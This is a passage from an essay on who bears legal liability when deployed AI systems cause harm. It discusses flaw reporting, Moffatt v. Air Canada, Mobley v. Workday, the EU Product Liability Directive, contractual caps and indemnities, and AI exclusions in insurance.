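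Victims have good reason to object to secrecy. The family in Xiangyang asked for training records and operating logs and did not get them, and a rule that kept everything connected with an accident secret would make such cases worse. The law can avoid this by protecting only the report. Victims could still obtain the robot's logs, the camera footage and the chatbot's saved conversations, but the manager's letter to the maker about what might have gone wrong could not be used against the centre.

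The American experience also suggests that fear of lawsuits is only part of the problem, because hospitals under-report despite having legal protection. Staff who don't know they have a duty to report won't do it, even when reporting is safe. A short form and a named contact may increase reporting as much as a change in the law would. Staying silent also carries legal risk, since a deployer that knew of a danger and told nobody will look worse if someone else gets hurt.

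### Privacy and confidentiality clauses

The hotel guest's conversation includes information about her health, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The builder rarely needs her name, room number or travel dates. The hotel can remove them, or staff can type the same question into the chatbot again and send the new conversation. A rare error may not reappear when the question is retyped, so the hotel should keep the original securely while the builder investigates. For facial recognition, the builder may need the image itself, and the shop would need a lawful basis for sharing it.

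Software contracts often forbid customers to share information about a product. A strict clause could stop one hotel from warning another about a chatbot, although it could not normally override a legal duty to report to a regulator. In US healthcare, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits how far developers of certified health-record software can stop customers from discussing matters such as its security and their experience of using it. Few other buyers of AI have such protection, so most have to negotiate it. A hotel could ask for a sentence in its contract allowing it to report safety problems to regulators, the model developer and other customers.

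The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, such as a dispatcher whose employer kept using a tool it knew to be dangerous. These rules protect the dispatcher from retaliation, but they do not protect the ambulance service from a lawsuit.

### Sharing reports of flaws

A deployer reporting a flaw may have to fill in separate forms for the builder, the model developer, a regulator and a public database. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents an open-source system that puts a report into a standard format and can send it to several recipients. Its creators compared 12 existing reporting systems, collected comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, and worked with partners including the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a reporting template as a starting point for making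 different rules compatible. Neither the system nor the template can make a builder read a report or act on it.

Shared reports are most valuable for failures that a single deployer would hardly ever see. Suppose a fault produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, and each of forty guesthouses has 250 conversations a month. One guesthouse will encounter the fault about once every 40 months and will probably take it for a fluke, but the forty together will encounter it about once a month. If they report to a shared list, perhaps one kept by their trade association, they could recognise a pattern within a few months.

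A shared list can also spread false alarms, and a competitor could use it to damage a builder's reputation, so whoever keeps it should check each report and let the builder respond. It is better to give the builder time to repair a security flaw before publishing it. If a certain phrase makes a chatbot reveal other guests' bookings, for example, publishing the phrase would help thieves. But a wrong answer about almonds can hurt someone without anyone exploiting it, so other hotels should hear about it the same day, even if the builder has not yet found the cause.

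## How the cost of harm is divided between deployer and developer

If a guest is hurt after a hotel's chatbot gives her a wrong answer, the company she claims from, whether the hotel or the chatbot's builder, may not bear the full cost. It may be able to recover some of the money from the other company.

Suppose her loss is £400,000, and a court finds the builder 60% responsible and the hotel 40%. In English law, each company is normally liable to her for the whole amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability. She can claim all of it from the hotel, and the hotel can then recover £240,000 from the builder. The 45:55 split in *Furmedge* likewise divided the cost between those liable and did not affect what the families received.

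| Situation | Guest receives | Hotel bears | Builder bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | £400,000 | £160,000 | £240,000 |
| The builder is bankrupt | £400,000 | £400,000 | nothing |
| The guest sues the hotel, whose contract limits its claim against the builder to £3,000 | £400,000 | £397,000 | £3,000 |
| The builder is bankrupt, and the law makes each company liable only for its own share | £160,000 | £160,000 | nothing |

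Some American states use the rule in the last row for at least some kinds of loss. It protects the hotel by making the guest bear most of the cost.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for about 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused it, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

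Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. He treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have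 to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The law professor Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers, the tribunal member, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but he did not describe what a careful airline would have done. Air Canada had given him little evidence. It did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and it never produced the contract terms it relied on. A hotel that could show its acceptance tests might do better, but it would still be unlikely to succeed in blaming the chatbot, because a chatbot is not a legal person and has no money.

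The decision does not mention who built the chatbot. If an outside company did, Air Canada's chance of recovering the $812.02 would have depended mainly on its contract with that company.

### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large American supplier of personnel systems, and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers, so Workday is defending itself over screening done for its customers.

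American discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (United States District Court, Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation. He claimed that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did not merely apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

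Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a supplier that designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the discrimination to be liable for it as intentional. Lin reasoned that if the supplier were not liable as an agent, nobody would be. She also wrote that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring, so her ruling lets an applicant sue the supplier as well as the employer.

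An agent normally works under someone else's control, yet employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, check the results, override them or end the contract. This is plausible, but customers can do most of those things with almost any software, so Lin's distinction between taking part in a decision and applying the customer's rules matters. For example, a supplier whose spreadsheet hides applicants without a driving licence, because the employer requires one, would not be an agent.

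The case is far from a final judgment. In 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but not the claims that the software disproportionately affects certain groups. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday denies that its tools discriminate or make hiring decisions. According to HR Dive, it also argues that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disproportionate effects.

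More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up this group and refuse the wider class actions the applicants want. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, since each customer decides whether to switch the features on. The applicants' statements concern 112 employers that had enabled an AI feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

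If Workday loses, it may be unable to make the employers share the cost. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, does not give employers that have paid claims the right to a contribution from others who were also responsible. An employer that lost such a case would have the same difficulty recovering money from Workday. A contract could require repayment, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that shift liability for discrimination. The applicant's choice of whom to sue could therefore decide who bears the cost.

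### The EU's new product liability rules

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 rules on strict liability for defective products covered software. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules. According to the European Parliament, it extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

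Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. EU countries often miss such deadlines. If one does, a victim there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Liability falls first on the manufacturer. The definition quoted by DataGuidance covers whoever develops or produces a product, including for its own use, so a hospital that trains its own screening program is a manufacturer. So is the builder of a hotel's chatbot, and the model's developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The definition also covers a company that has a product designed or made, or that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. The hotel is normally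 not a manufacturer, but if it hides the builder's name and launches the chatbot as its own product, a guest could argue that it has presented itself as one.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Unlike Article 25 of the AI Act, this rule isn't limited to high-risk systems. For example, a rental firm that adds kicks to a robot designed to walk and wave could be liable as the manufacturer if the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee the change and the kicks create a new hazard. The firm would have a defence if the injury came from a part that its change did not affect, such as a faulty battery.

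DataGuidance notes that a software update, or an AI system's continued learning, can count as a substantial modification. The original maker also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, so it can't argue that the chatbot was safe when the hotel first switched it on.

Under the directive, once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would have helped a family like the one in Xiangyang, but mainly in a lawsuit against the robot's maker. If the museum or its contractor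 held the operating logs, ordinary national rules would decide whether the family could obtain them.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's or discrimination of the kind Mobley alleged. It also excludes information from its definition of a product, so a developer might argue that a false statement about nuts is bad information, not defective software. This argument seems weak because the software composed the statement rather than just displaying someone else's text, but a court will probably have to settle it.

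National law still governs claims that a deployer was careless. A family that blames a shopping centre for the lack of a barrier must therefore prove fault under the ordinary rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. If a defective robot and a missing barrier both contributed to an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation and must try to recover part of it from the centre.

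### American laws and bills

Two bills in the US Congress would place liability on different parties. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue a developer for a defective design or an inadequate warning. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

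The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer that published certain information about its model and the model's limits would be immune from many lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals use it. The professional would remain liable. This would give developers a reason to publish what they know, but a doctor who has read about a rare error may still miss it. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

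States have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Laws like these rule out the argument that Rivers rejected, but they do not determine how a developer and a deployer should share the cost.

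### When a precaution is worth its cost

A deployer's liability for negligence depends on which precautions it should have taken. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed the test as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. English courts weigh the same factors but rarely do the arithmetic.

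Suppose a safety check costs £20,000 and cuts the chance of a £5 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The check reduces the expected loss from £100,000 to £25,000. That £75,000 saving is far more than the check costs, so a deployer that skipped it would probably be negligent. A second £20,000 check that cut the chance only from 0.5% to 0.3% would reduce the expected loss by £10,000, so under the formula a deployer would not be negligent for skipping it.

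The calculation has to include everyone's losses. If a deployer expects to bear only a fifth of the £5 million, a £20,000 check would reduce its own expected losses by only £15,000. It therefore has a financial reason to skip the check, even though a court would call that negligent. The division of liability can thus affect how many people get hurt, as well as who pays.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the legal test is whether a deployer could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way in which it happened. Deployers might object that nobody can predict what an AI system will do, but on this view a system's known unpredictability is part of the risk and a reason to take more precautions. This seems right, and it means that a hotel could be liable for harm caused by a false sentence about granola even if it could not have foreseen that particular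 sentence.

The formula is much less precise in practice than it looks. The hotel chain that held 300 test conversations without a failure could not tell from them whether the failure rate was zero or 0.5%. Damage to a child's teeth also has no obvious price. But rough figures are often enough to identify clearly worthwhile precautions, such as a £500 barrier around a robot that kicks.

### Should the deployer pay first?

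One view is that the victim should be able to claim from the deployer, whoever was at fault:

1. The deployer chose to expose these people to the system, and it chose the place, the task and the safeguards.
2. The victim knows who the deployer is and can usually sue it in her own country.
3. The deployer can recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault.

The first two premises are mostly true. A guest knows the hotel's name but has probably never heard of the company that trained the model. Deployers would also have a strong reason to choose their suppliers carefully.

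The third premise is often false. A twelve-room guesthouse that accepted a developer's standard terms may recover almost nothing from the developer, so it would in effect be insuring a much larger company against its own mistakes. The developer would then have less reason to fix its model. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that regulation that places the whole burden on one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would still hold the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, but would also hold others responsible according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

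Blycha and colleagues call strict liability (liability without fault) for deployers an open question. They warn that it would impede the use of AI agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

### Should the developer pay?

The case for making the developer pay relies on its technical control:

1. Some harm comes from faults that only the developer can repair.
2. A single repair protects the public everywhere, whereas each deployer can protect only its own visitors.
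3. Whoever can prevent harm most cheaply should bear its cost, because it will then have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose 500 hotels use a chatbot with a fault that its developer can fix for £200,000. The fix costs £400 per hotel, less than a hotel would spend on almost any check of its own. For such faults, the argument for holding the developer liable is convincing, and it supports the EU's decision to make manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness.

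By the same reasoning, however, the deployer should pay when it can prevent the harm more cheaply. A robot maker could hardly have put up barriers at the shows in Linyi and Urumqi. If makers had to pay for every such injury, venues would have less reason to spend money on barriers. Makers would charge careful customers for accidents caused by careless ones, or forbid performances near the public. "The developer" may also be several companies. Making a model developer pay for a builder's faulty instructions is no more justified than making the hotel pay.

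### Should both be liable in full?

Joint and several liability avoids choosing a single party in advance. Its defenders can argue as follows:

1. If the developer and the deployer each wrongfully contributed to one injury, neither should escape because the other did too.
2. The companies hold the logs and contracts, so they are better placed than the victim to work out their shares.
3. They can settle those shares between themselves after the victim has received her money.

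A deployer that took reasonable care would normally pay nothing under this arrangement, since it covers only parties that the law already holds liable.

If a supplier cannot pay its share of the damages, the other organisations at fault have to cover it. Suppose a rental firm is 90% responsible for a £1 million injury and a shopping centre is 10% responsible. If the firm is bankrupt, the centre pays the full £1 million, ten times its share. The council and the event company were in this position in *Furmedge*. This also gives victims' lawyers a reason to look for the richest company with any fault, which in AI cases will often be a large model developer.

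This result is hard on the centre, but if it does not pay the missing £900,000, the loss falls on the injured person, who did nothing wrong, or on the taxpayer. The centre at least chose the rental firm and could have asked for its insurance policy. Full liability therefore seems the best of the three arrangements for serious physical injuries. The objection is stronger when the solvent company was only slightly at fault. Legislators could address it by limiting what such a company owes, as China does for venues, or by requiring the riskiest suppliers to carry insurance.

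Full liability also works badly if a second lawsuit would cost the companies too much. A hotel that has paid a guest £2,000 will not spend £30,000 proving that the model was at fault. For small claims, whoever the victim sues will usually bear the cost unless a contract makes it easy to recover the money from the other company.

### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events. A liability cap is the most that one party must pay the other under their contract. Software suppliers often set the cap at the fees the customer paid in the previous year, so a hotel with a £3,000 annual subscription could have to bear £397,000 of a £400,000 claim.

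Suppliers write most of these contracts and protect themselves more than their customers. The contract-data company TermScout found that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability while only 38% capped the customer's, according to a 2025 article on Stanford Law School's website. The indemnities that large model developers advertise have mostly covered copyright claims, so they would not help a hotel whose guest had an allergic reaction. Some suppliers also require customers to indemnify them, so the hotel could have to reimburse its supplier if the guest brought a claim against the supplier.

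A contract between two companies doesn't usually reduce what either owes a victim who never signed it. English law prevents a business from excluding its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the Product Liability Directive makes similar exclusions ineffective against victims. But companies can generally agree between themselves who bears the cost. English law on contribution expressly gives effect to such agreements, so if a contract caps the builder's share, a court may have to apply the cap even if it would otherwise make the builder pay 60%. Colorado is an exception because it limits the use of contracts to shift liability for discrimination.

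The directive allows one such agreement, in which a company that builds a small firm's software into its product agrees not to recover compensation from that firm. This can help the small firm find customers, but it also weakens the firm's financial reason to prevent defects.

Caps and indemnities can be fair. A builder that charges £3,000 a year can't accept unlimited liability for every hotel without raising its price. Two large companies may also sensibly assign a risk to whichever can insure it more cheaply. A cap is a problem when it protects the company that could have prevented the harm. A hotel with some bargaining power should ask for a much higher cap for personal injuries, and for an indemnity against faults in the chatbot that the hotel did not cause. In return, the builder could reasonably ask for an indemnity against harm caused by the hotel's changes, such as an instruction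 never to refer guests to staff.

### Insurance and its exclusions

An indemnity is worthless if the company that gave it can't pay, so a deployer should also ask what insurance covers it. An insurer that has paid for a deployer's mistake can often take over the deployer's claim against the developer, unless the contract rules this out.

Insurance also changes who has a reason to take precautions. If the deployer's policy covers everything above the first £10,000 of a loss, the £20,000 check described earlier reduces the deployer's expected loss by only £150 and the insurer's by £74,850. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to require the check, or to charge less to customers who carry it out, but it must understand the system to do either well.

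Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which a hotel typically relies on when a guest gets hurt, and removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion, for any use of AI, in some policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Insurers choose whether to use these exclusions, so their existence does not show how many policies now exclude AI. A few specialist insurers instead sell policies that cover losses from faulty AI.

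A hotel could therefore be insured for a wrong answer from its receptionist but not for the same answer from its chatbot. It should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers injuries resulting from the chatbot's answers. A shopping centre that uses robots should ask about them separately, because an exclusion limited to generative AI might not apply to a robot that performs a fixed routine, but a wider AI exclusion might.

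Chinese insurers have begun to sell cover for robot shows. An insurance employee told 胡 that her company offers third-party liability insurance, which pays for injuries and property damage that a robot accidentally causes to others. She called these products immature. Robots and their uses vary so much that responsibility and the size of a loss are hard to establish after an accident, so the company negotiates most policies individually. It works mainly with leading robot makers. Rental firms are keener to buy the cover, but the numbers are still small.

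Luo, the lawyer who analysed the Xiangyang case, told Hu that insurers struggle to set a price because they have almost no past claims to learn from, each generation of robots differs from the last, and makers may not want to share their data. He added that traffic police issue an official finding on responsibility after a car accident, whereas a person injured by a robot usually has no such finding and has to go to court.

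Compulsory insurance would be the most direct way to deal with rental firms that can't pay for injuries. Ontario already requires ride operators to carry it. If insurers refused to cover the smallest robot firms, those firms could not perform, which would hurt honest newcomers. But when a firm can neither pay for an injury nor find an insurer that will, the children in the front row bear the risk.
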